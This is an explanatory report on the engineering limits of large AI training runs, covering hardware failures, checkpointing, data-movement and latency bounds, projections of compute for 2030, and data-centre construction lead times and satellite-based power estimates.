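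Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, spread over several data centres, but doesn't give the total number of chips. Hardware failures interrupted the job several times an hour. When part of the machine failed, the rest carried on at about 97% of normal speed, and each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, down from 10 minutes or more previously. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats or later undone, so useful work took up about 89% of the time.

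OpenAI has disclosed even less about GPT-4.5. It trained the model across several data centres, but hasn't published a technical paper reporting the chip count, utilisation or interruptions.

### Meta's test with 98,304 GPUs

The only detailed public measurements from around 100,000 chips come from one short test by Salpekar and colleagues. They divided 98,304 H100s in four data-centre buildings into 12 groups and gave each group its own copy of a model with several trillion parameters. Because messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack, the engineers kept each copy inside one building, so that only the gradients had to travel between buildings.

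The system is designed so that 11 groups can keep training while the twelfth recovers. To rejoin, the recovering group downloads the current model from the others during a step and contributes a gradient of zero, so it catches up without making the others wait. When the engineers shut down one group as a test, its failure and later return stalled the whole job for about three minutes in total, compared with ten minutes for a full restart.

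The useful-time figures are calculations from these stalls, assuming one failure every 18 minutes. A synchronous job would train for 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time. With the new method, the job trains at full strength for 8 minutes and with 11 of its 12 groups for another 7:

**(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%**

Engineering is worth a lot of money at this scale. Meta would need about 80,000 extra GPUs to make up for the difference between 44% and 80%. They would cost $2.5 billion at the price per chip used earlier, excluding buildings. Even buying them wouldn't really work, because a larger synchronous job would fail more often and take longer to restart.

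But the 44% may be too low. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 98,304 GPUs would have a failure about every 51 minutes, and a synchronous job would train for 80% of the time. Either failures per chip nearly tripled at the larger scale, perhaps because the cluster was new, or the assumed 18 minutes between failures is too short. At 51 minutes, the new method would reach about 93%, the same as Google's figure for Gemini 2.5.

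The test also doesn't prove that the method can produce a good model. Salpekar and colleagues checked this with much smaller models on 256 GPUs, where repeated failures made progress less smooth but barely changed the result. They argue, correctly, that hardly anyone can afford to repeat a full-scale run for comparison, but some problems only appear at full scale.

Evidence for even larger clusters comes from simulations. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each group of chips spare copies of other groups' data, so that training can continue when servers fail. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this shortens training by 40–50% compared with ordinary duplication. It also makes the chips do two to three times as much computation, so the added reliability would be expensive.

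There is also little evidence about training across distant sites. Meta's four buildings were close together, and neither Google nor OpenAI has given the distances between the data centres it used.

### Whether efficiency fell as clusters grew

In the table, utilisation refers to 16-bit arithmetic unless marked otherwise. The last column is calculated from the reported interruptions, except for the 98,304-GPU test, where it follows from the assumed 18 minutes.

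| Training run | Chips | Utilisation | Useful time | Interruptions per 1,000 chips per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | up to 47% | about 44% | about 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | about 35% | – | – |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 | – | 97% | – |
| MegaScale | 12,288 | 55% | over 90% (separate run) | – |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 38–41% | over 90% | 3.3 |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | – | 95–97% | 2.0 |
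| Gemini 2.5 | several times 8,960 | – | 93% | – |
| Meta, short test | 98,304 | 45%, or 23% if 8-bit | 44% or 80% (calculated) | 5.7 |

Developers have reported too few runs, on set-ups that differ too much, to estimate how utilisation changes with the size of the job. Llama 3 used a faster chip than MegaScale, and faster chips are harder to keep busy because they need data sooner. Salpekar and colleagues don't state the numerical precision they used to reach 450 trillion FLOP per second, so their utilisation could be 45% or half that.

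Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. When ByteDance went from 3,072 to 12,288 GPUs with the same model and batch size, utilisation fell from 59.1% to 55.2%. Together with Meta's drop from 43% to 41%, this suggests that adding chips reduces efficiency only slightly. The loss may be smaller if the model grows along with the cluster. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports that utilisation rose as the model and cluster grew together, up to 3,072 GPUs, because larger models have larger matrices, which keep each chip busier.

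Software made a bigger difference than cluster size in ByteDance's tests. Quadrupling the number of GPUs lowered utilization by 4 percentage points, while using MegaScale instead of Megatron-LM raised it by 14 points on the largest cluster.

The share of useful time rose from under half for OPT to 95% or more on jobs ten to thirty times as large, so larger clusters haven't meant more lost time overall. Among the most recent runs, though, the share may fall with size. Jouppi and colleagues give 97% for the first Gemini model and 93% for the larger Gemini 2.5 run, and Meta expects 80% on 98,304 GPUs after 95–97% on about 32,000. Two comparisons aren't enough to establish a trend, especially since Meta's 80% is a calculation.

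The rate of failures per chip shows no clear relation to the size of the job. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two GPU failures a week on what the survey gives as 384 GPUs. That is 3–5 a week per 1,000 chips, about the same as Llama 3 on a cluster 43 times as large. Larger jobs still stop more often because they have more parts. They can stay efficient only if engineers shorten each stop or prevent more failures, which engineers have mostly managed to do so far.

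These reports probably make large-scale training look easier than it is. Developers publish papers about models they finished and systems that worked. They rarely mention runs they abandoned, and a developer whose cluster worked only half the time would have little reason to say so. Developers also choose their own measures. Google's 93% counts steps that the chips later had to repeat, while ByteDance's figure for its production run counts only steps that moved training forward.

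The papers give a fair idea of what engineers have achieved but almost no information about how many hours it took. A utilisation of 41% could be the result of work by ten people or three hundred. The earlier estimates of staff costs therefore had to rely on lists of authors.

### How engineering knowledge spreads

Open software has probably spread more of this knowledge than anything else. OPT split its matrices with the method from Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and MegaScale started from the same software. Meta trained Llama 3 with PyTorch, a free software library, and used a diagnostic tool built into it to find out why jobs had stalled. A new team can start from this code without having to work out again how to split a model.

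Developers get warnings and ideas from each other's papers, but less of the practical detail. The team behind Salamandra, a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, knew of earlier logbooks that listed problems day by day. But according to *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), someone still had to resubmit the job by hand after every interruption, which a standard feature of the cluster's scheduling software could have done. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that engineers running a cluster of 480 GPUs kept four spare servers ready because hardware problems occurred almost every week.

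The largest developers often say that they have solved a problem but don't explain how. Google reported in July 2025 that Gemini 2.5's training could continue when some chips failed. Meta described a similar ability seven months later, and Salpekar and colleagues note that Google had given no further details. Meta had to develop its own version, which included writing new communication software because Nvidia's standard library couldn't easily add and remove groups of chips during a job.

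People take some of the missing knowledge with them when they change employers. The paper on Meta's 98,304-GPU test lists one author at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, and another at Genesis Molecular AI. A footnote in the OPT paper likewise marks authors who did the work while at Meta. Nobody seems to have measured how much these moves speed up a competitor, but a few people who have seen a large cluster fail could probably save a new team months.

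Some knowledge is hard to transfer because it applies to only one cluster, such as which servers tend to corrupt data or which alarms staff can ignore. It may also be impossible to acquire before the cluster exists. Meta learned some of what it needed early by simulating a job with 100,000 GPUs on ordinary processors. In the simulation, groups of GPUs needed nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the first test on GPUs gave the same result. But the simulation couldn't show problems in the GPUs themselves, and in the real test engineers found a software bug and a power-control delay that each added 45 seconds to the stall.

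Once a developer has trained a model at a given scale, doing it again takes far fewer people. In an OpenAI video from April 2025, Sam Altman said that GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people, and a colleague estimated that five to ten people could by then retrain a model at GPT-4's level. Most of the scarce engineering effort therefore seems to go into the first run at each new scale.

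## Calculated limits on the size of a training run

No developer has reported training one model on a million chips, so researchers have to calculate whether it could work. They start from measurements of existing hardware, such as how often a chip fails or how long a message between two chips takes, and work out how large a run could get before it became wasteful or impossible.

### How often to save a checkpoint

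The best time between checkpoints balances the pause for each save against the work that a failure destroys. Suppose that each save stops training for c seconds, that the job saves after every t seconds of training, and that failures come M seconds apart on average. Saving adds c/t seconds to each second of useful training. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two saves, so it destroys t/2 seconds of work on average, which adds t/(2M). Together:

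**Extra time = c/t + t/(2M)**

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −c/t² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives the standard result:

**Best interval = √(2 × c × M)**

At that interval, the two terms are equal and the extra time comes to √(2c/M).

Llama 3's training job had about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or one every three hours on 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would fail every 30 minutes and a job on a million chips every 3 minutes.

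| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval, one-minute saves | Extra time | Best interval, one-second saves | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 19 minutes | 10% | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% | 1 minute | 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 82% | 19 seconds | 11% |

The 82% is too low, because the formula is accurate only when the time between failures is much longer than the time a save takes. A job that fails every 3 minutes on average and saves every 2.4 will often fail more than once before it reaches the next save. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* derives an exact version, in which the expected time from one save to the next is M × (e^(t/M) − 1) + c. For a million chips and one-minute saves, the best interval is about 2 minutes and the run takes 92% extra time, so the chips do useful work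 just over half the time. This version assumes that nothing fails during a save. If failures can also happen during saves, the useful share drops to about 39%.

Both versions also leave out restart time. Meta's 98,304-GPU job took ten minutes to restart fully. If a million-chip job failed every three minutes and took ten to restart, it would hardly ever train, however quickly it saved its progress. Fast recovery therefore matters at least as much as fast saving.

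Epoch AI estimates that each of Llama 3's saves took about 2.5 seconds. At that speed, the best interval between saves is 4 minutes, and about 2% of training time is lost. The time between failures would shrink to the length of a save only at about 70 million chips. Chips can save faster by copying their state into the memory of other chips instead of sending it to storage. Making four copies would take 0.32 seconds, which raises the threshold to about 560 million chips. If the model grew along with the cluster, the threshold would be at least 94 billion chips.

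Training has almost stopped at those thresholds, and efficiency falls much earlier. By the simple formula, the extra time reaches 10% at about 360,000 chips with 2.5-second saves, and at about 2.8 million with 0.32-second saves. That is still far beyond any cluster in the developers' reports, so the conclusion in Epoch AI's title seems right, provided recovery is nearly instant. Epoch AI assumes spare servers are always ready to take over. A million-chip cluster would need about 480 of them, or 0.4% of its servers, if replacing a broken one took a day. Developers would still need ordinary storage, because a power cut could destroy every copy in the chips' memory at once.

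The failure rate is uncertain, and Meta's later figures imply anywhere from one failure per 30,000 chip-hours to one per 83,000. Because the loss grows only with the square root of the failure rate, using either figure would change the percentages in the table by less than a third.

### Why added chips end up waiting

A chip can compute only as fast as numbers reach it. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can do about 1e15 multiplications a second, each with an addition, but it can move only 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory. To run at full speed, it has to do about 300 multiplications for every byte it moves. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes d³ multiplications and moves 3d² bytes, which is d/3 multiplications per byte. So the H100 needs matrices with at least about 900 rows.

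If engineers divide one such multiplication among eight chips, each chip gets a piece half as long in every dimension. Each chip then does an eighth of the arithmetic but still moves a quarter of the data, so it does only half as much arithmetic per byte. The same problem affects the links between chips, which are slower than a chip's own memory.

Training a larger model doesn't fully solve this. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used result from 2022, developers get the best model for their compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training compute is 120 times the square of the number of parameters. A run with 100 times the compute therefore trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. If the batch stays the same size, the run needs ten times as many steps. Finishing in the same three months takes 100 times as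 many chips, and each chip has a tenth as much work per step.

Larger batches would give each chip more to do, but they hardly help beyond the critical batch size, because the estimate of how to change the parameters is already accurate enough.

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) built a simulator that tries every way of dividing a model among GPUs and finds the smallest cluster able to finish training in three months. They assumed that batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, and counted a run as inefficient once utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. With H100s on a standard network, runs become inefficient at about 2e28 FLOP, or 7e28 for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The older A100 stays efficient up to 3e28, because Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic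 speed more than the speed of its memory and network.

The limit of 2e28 FLOP is 40 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. The largest run would reach this limit in late 2027 if its compute grew 5x a year from July 2025, or in mid-2029 if it grew 2.5x a year. Under the assumptions of the earlier 100-day example, a run of this size would need 5.8 million H100s, more than three times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and would cost about $38 billion at October's rental price.

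### The latency limit

A developer with enough money could go past 2e28 FLOP and accept that its chips would often be idle. But latency, the minimum delay before an operation finishes or a message arrives, sets a limit that adding chips can't raise. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives this limit in a few steps.

A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so with batches of B tokens it takes 20N/B steps. In each step, the data passes forward and backward through every layer, with two matrix multiplications each way. These four multiplications have to happen one after another, and each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. The whole run must fit into the available time:

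**20N/B × 4 × number of layers × latency ≤ training time**

The largest possible model with 120 layers, trained for three months with 4 million tokens per batch (as for GPT-3), has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2e31 FLOP to train. Each of its nearly two billion training steps would last 4.3 milliseconds.

Both limits are rough. They vary with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, so tripling that ratio would raise them ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assume that GPUs never fail and that the software always uses the best possible arrangement, so real runs would probably do somewhat worse.

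The table shows how far their efficiency limit would move if hardware or training methods improved. It covers three-month runs of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

| Change | Efficient up to |
|---|---|
| None (H100s on a standard network) | 2e28 FLOP |
| All latencies cut tenfold | 1e29 |
| Links between servers as fast as those inside them | 4e29 |
| Both | 5e31 |
| Larger batches, by a newer formula | 3e30 |
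| Larger batches, growing as fast as DeepSeek reported | 3e33 |

Faster links alone raise the limit by a factor of 20, but a tenfold cut in latency is perhaps the most that hardware like today's could achieve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better connections would raise the limit at most a hundredfold, although their simulation of both hardware changes shows an increase of about 2,500-fold.

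Faster connections between servers were already on sale in 2024. The researchers calculate that these would allow efficient training runs of about 1e30 FLOP. A run of that size would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so money would probably limit training runs before bandwidth did.

Batch size matters even more, but researchers know little about it. The newer formula for it appeared only days before the paper and implies batches of about 100 million tokens for a 2e28 FLOP run, compared with 4 million for GPT-3. Epoch AI suspects that leading developers have better, unpublished formulas. Wider models with fewer layers would also help, but there is little research on how much quality they would lose. Training on fewer tokens per parameter would shorten the run too, but would produce a worse model for the same compute.

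### Why very long runs lose

A longer run would ease several of these limits. It would let a developer train a larger model, whose larger matrices can keep more chips busy. Both data-movement limits therefore grow with the square of the training time. A run of nine months instead of three could reach about 2e29 FLOP before becoming inefficient.

But a developer that trains for years will lose to a competitor that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, asked when a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline should start. Suppose the compute a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. Starting a day later costs one day out of a run of length L, or a share 1/L of the compute. It also buys chips that are better by a share g. Waiting pays as long as g is larger than 1/L, so:

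**Longest sensible run = 1/g**

With the 2022 estimate that g was 0.28 a year for hardware, the longest sensible run was 3.6 years. Better algorithms give a second reason to wait, and adding their rate of 0.54 reduced the limit to 1.2 years. Adding the growth rate of budgets, 1.03, reduced it to 6.5 months for a developer that had to buy everything at the start.

More recently, Epoch AI put progress at 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for hardware:

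**1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months**

This is the estimate of about nine months given earlier, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the length of training runs keeps growing 1.4x a year, it would reach this estimate in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast algorithms improve. If they improve 2x a year instead of 3x, the longest sensible run is about a year, and at 6x it is less than six months. So if progress slowed, developers would have a reason to train for longer, which would partly offset the slowdown in compute growth.

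Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *The longest training run* objected that developers can also add new hardware and software to a run in progress. Developers can add chips during a run, which is why Epoch AI's newer estimate leaves out growing budgets. The objection applies less to algorithms, and one commenter conceded that a major change to the model's design or training data mostly benefits new runs. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps buying better chips but can't change its algorithms after the start. With the 2022 growth rates, the best length for a run in that case is 10.2 months, so the objection hardly changes the result.

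### What Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI combined estimates for power, chips, data and latency to calculate the largest training run that would be technically possible by 2030. The result was about 2e29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and in line with growth of 4x a year.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power on one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
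| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Power would probably run out first, followed by chips. A 2e29 FLOP training run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3's, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and the run to last three times as long. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

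Epoch AI expected the power capacity of American data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 of those going to uses other than AI. If the leading company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts for that run. Epoch AI took its growth rates from utilities and analysts and didn't assume a rapid, large-scale programme of power-plant construction. It judged that the plants for such a programme would be affordable, since power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips, but that the need for transmission lines and grid connections could delay them.

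For chips, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. The median estimate was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

Data was the most uncertain constraint. The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens, some 30 times the largest known training set in 2024. Training on all of it would allow a model 30 times as large and a run with 900 times the compute, or about 8e28 FLOP. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens, but Epoch AI didn't know how much they would improve a model's reasoning. Developers could also generate text with existing models, though by one rough calculation this would double the compute needed.

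The latency range looks close to the 2e31 derived above, but this is partly a coincidence. Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the size rumoured for GPT-4, and runs of up to nine months, both of which raise the limit. It also allowed for delays between servers, which lower the limit by making each layer about ten times slower.

The study's result of 2e29 FLOP is ten times the efficiency limit of 2e28 FLOP, which it didn't include among its constraints. The two results are compatible if the run lasts nine months, or if developers use faster links or larger batches. But a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP on the standard H100 network would waste a lot of computing power.

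### How the estimates have held up

Chip production has grown near the upper end of the study's projected range. The study assumed that manufacturers would make 30–100% more AI processors each year and that processors would get 44% faster each year, so the amount of new computing power would grow 1.9–2.9x annually. Sales have grown about 2.5x. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that total capacity grew 2.6x in a year, and that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The study estimated that the whole world had the equivalent of 1.5–3.5 million H100s at the start of 2024.

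The study assumed the largest training run could use 26% of the world's AI chips, which now looks too high for one developer. OpenAI, the largest user among the five frontier developers, had about 11% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025.

A 2e29 FLOP training run needs about 20 million H100-equivalents. If chip sales grow 2.5x in 2026 and spending then stays level while chips keep improving, manufacturers will have sold about 290 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. If the leading developer had 11% of them, it would have about 32 million, which is enough for the run if it used most of them for nothing else for several months.

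Epoch AI has become less confident that training compute will keep growing at the old rate. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, it expects larger projects to take longer, which would slow the growth of compute. To reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 3x a year from Grok 4. If nobody had surpassed Grok 4 by late 2026, it would have to grow a little over 4x a year from then on.

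### Training across distant sites

If no single campus can get 6 gigawatts, a developer has to connect several. Each site can hold its own copy of the model, as in Meta's test across four buildings, so the sites exchange only gradients, once per step.

Epoch AI calculated the delay for an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre connecting data centres across the United States. Light in fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so it takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop. Each exchange of data takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds, which allows about 240 million exchanges in 300 days. With one batch of 60 million tokens per exchange, this would allow a run of about 6e31 FLOP, so distance alone is not much of an obstacle.

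Bandwidth is a tighter limit, because the sites have to send a number for every parameter:

**Time per exchange = 2 × parameters × 8 bits ÷ bandwidth + 110 milliseconds**

If each site has one modern network switch of 51.2 terabits per second, an exchange for a model with 16 trillion parameters takes about 5 seconds. This would limit a 300-day run to about 3e28 FLOP. But developers can install many switches, and switches are getting faster. Epoch AI thought 4,000–20,000 terabits per second between sites would be achievable by 2030, enough for 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

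A 2e29 FLOP run would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters. If the run lasted 300 days, each step could take 1.9 seconds. By the same formula, the sites would need about 360 terabits per second, the capacity of seven of today's switches. This assumes the chips can keep computing throughout the data exchange. If they had to wait for it to finish, the sites would need about 8,000 terabits per second to keep the wait to no more than a tenth of each step. That is still within Epoch AI's range, and Epoch AI expects the extra fibre to cost little compared with the chips.

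Batch size also matters. With batches of 4 million tokens, each step of the same run could last only 0.13 seconds, and the signal would spend most of that time travelling. Developers could avoid some of the waiting with asynchronous training, in which the sites don't keep their copies of the model continuously synchronised. *LLM training at scale* calls this technique nascent.

### Who would pay, and who would build it

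The 2024 study leaves open whether anyone would want to pay for a 2e29 FLOP run. It priced the cluster at hundreds of billions of dollars. The amortised cost would be lower. At October 2026 prices, the run would cost about $380 billion on H100s with 16-bit arithmetic. Four more years of improvement at 1.49x a year would reduce this to about $77 billion, and 8-bit arithmetic could halve that.

Current frontier runs cost about $500 million, so spending on the largest run would have to grow 3x to 3.5x a year until 2030. That is near the top of estimates of past growth and much faster than the growth in Cotra's forecast, in which the largest run costs less than $6 billion in 2030.

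Epoch AI thought that investors might be convinced if a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI's total revenue reached that annual rate in early 2026, although it came from several models. Even so, OpenAI seems to use only roughly 6% of its compute for final training runs, far less than the study's 80%.

None of these calculations includes the number of engineers needed or the time their work would take. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulator finds the best way to divide a model among millions of chips, but a developer would still have to write software that runs it at full speed. Epoch AI found no practical limit from hardware failures, but it expected that saving a run's progress to chip memory would take significant engineering work. At the time, only Google had shown that this method worked in a large run.

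## Construction sites and lead times

Before a developer can train a model on millions of chips, someone has to build the data centres and power supplies for those chips. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that this construction would slow the growth of compute, because each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year of lead time.

### How lead time grows with scale

The argument compares what a developer has to do at each level of spending.

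| Step | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

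A developer can rent about a thousand chips from a cloud company within days, which is enough for a training run of about 1e24 FLOP. A developer that wants tens of thousands usually buys them and waits for delivery. Meta once waited six months for 10,000 A100s. Hundreds of thousands of chips often need a new building. A million chips can use more than a gigawatt and may need a new power plant. The largest American plants have taken two to six years to build.

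Beyond that, the chip factories become too small. Chipmakers can add machines from the Dutch manufacturer ASML, but these take 12–18 months to arrive and longer to reach full production. At around $300 billion of investment, chipmakers may have to build new factories.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly argued in 2023 that anyone can rent a GPU within minutes unless the order is larger than the supplier's stock. They gave a lead time of three to five years for a new factory, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *GATE* cites 1.6 to 2.2 years, based on a sample of 635 factories built between 1990 and 2020. This range counts from the start of construction, so it excludes planning and permits.

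Epoch AI's projection starts from OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If that stock grows 2.2x a year, the time it takes to reach $1 trillion is:

**ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years**

Counting from mid-2025, this gives late 2030. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would move the date only to 2032. Epoch AI gets about 2035 because it expects investors to wait for the results of each increase before paying for the next, so the delays add up.

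A simple version of the calculation treats each 2.2x increase as one stage. Each stage adds log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 0.34 years to the lead time, so the stages take 1 year, 1.3 years, 1.7 years and so on.

| Compute stock | On trend | With longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| $350 billion | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
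| $770 billion | mid-2030 | late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2034 |

Epoch AI notes that lead times might grow less than this, because companies could apply for permits before they have the funding, a government could pay to speed up construction, and robots might eventually do some of the building. It also says the effect might be only half as large, but it describes this as four months per tenfold increase instead of eight, which is inconsistent with the year it uses everywhere else. At four months, the calculation above reaches $1 trillion in early 2032. Lead times could also grow more than estimated, because Epoch AI notes that it left out the time needed to train enough workers.

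The weakest part of the argument seems to be the assumption that investors hold back until they see results. A company that starts a larger site every year will also open a larger site every year, even if each one takes four years to build. Longer lead times alone therefore add less than two years of delay by the time the stock reaches $1 trillion. The rest of the delay happens only if investors do hold back.

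### Measuring a data centre from above

Companies announce many data centres but seldom say how much of each one is running, so researchers look at satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: rows of cooling equipment with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

The cooling equipment matters most. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity shows roughly how much power they can draw:

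**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**Total power = IT power × peak PUE**

IT power is the power that the servers and network can use. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for most others. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies.

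Researchers estimate each cooling unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the site lists a water flow equivalent to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

Permits are also useful when there is no cooling equipment to count yet. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size. Many sites have enough backup power to run everything, though this is less and less true of the largest sites. When a company discloses its chips, Epoch AI can multiply their number by the power each one needs, which is more reliable than counting fans.

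About 80% of the IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In one larger error, Epoch AI mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside.

It is harder to tell whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, unless the power or cooling is late. In April 2026, it estimated that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 0.6 gigawatts in operation, but halved the estimate after Oracle published a lower figure.

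Company announcements can be unreliable guides to construction progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its developer, Khazna. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, although an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. Khazna originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by that April it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

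### How long a gigawatt takes

In November 2025, Epoch AI reported that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power, and summarised this as build times that "can be 2 years or less" (Epoch AI, 2025). Much of the range came from forecasts, because Epoch AI expected five of the sites to reach a gigawatt only in 2026. A year later, those forecasts can be checked against Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and its late-November list of the largest sites. The last column multiplies IT power by the standard PUE values.

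| Site | Forecast for one gigawatt | IT power, November 2026 | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI), Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW | 1.3 GW |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | 636 MW | 0.8 GW |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | under 473 MW | under 0.6 GW |
| OpenAI, Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.2 GW |

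Three of the five sites had passed a gigawatt by November 2026, and at least two were late. Site data that Epoch AI published in June 2026 suggests that New Carlisle reached a gigawatt around March, two months behind the forecast. Colossus 2 had half its present computing power in April, and Epoch AI expected the rest in July. If the rest came on schedule, Colossus 2 took about 17 months instead of the 12 that xAI had projected. Construction in Abilene began in June 2024, so Abilene took between two and two and a half years. These times are still slightly shorter than the two to three years in the table of lead times.

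Prometheus shows how uncertain the estimates are. In June, Epoch AI listed it as the world's largest AI data centre, with the computing power of 760,000 H100s. By late November, it was no longer among the five largest, even though the fifth-largest had the equivalent of only 637,000. Epoch AI must have lowered its estimate or changed how it divides the site.

The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. When Epoch AI varied the data within its likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for a single site's electrical power doubles more slowly, every ten months, or 2.3x a year. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips do more computing with the same power.

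Growth will probably slow over the next year. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2028. That would bring the record back within the trend's margin of error, but growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would average only 2.2x a year.

The power figures suggest a similar slowdown. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. An increase from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts to that level would mean a doubling time of about 16 months. Companies could still announce larger sites, but they would have to build unusually fast to open them before 2028.

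Construction and lead times do not yet limit the largest training run, whose size depends more on what else developers want to do with their chips. If Colossus 2 trained a single model for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, it could do about 7.6e27 FLOP, 15 times as much as was used to train Grok 4. Developers can also connect several sites for a single run.

### Colossus in 122 days

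The best-known counterexample to long lead times is xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis. According to a report by the investment firm BOND, it was completed in 2024, 122 days after work on site began, which is about half the time it takes to build an average American house. xAI says others had told it to expect 24 months. Heffernan writes in *SpaceX* that xAI then doubled the site to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days.

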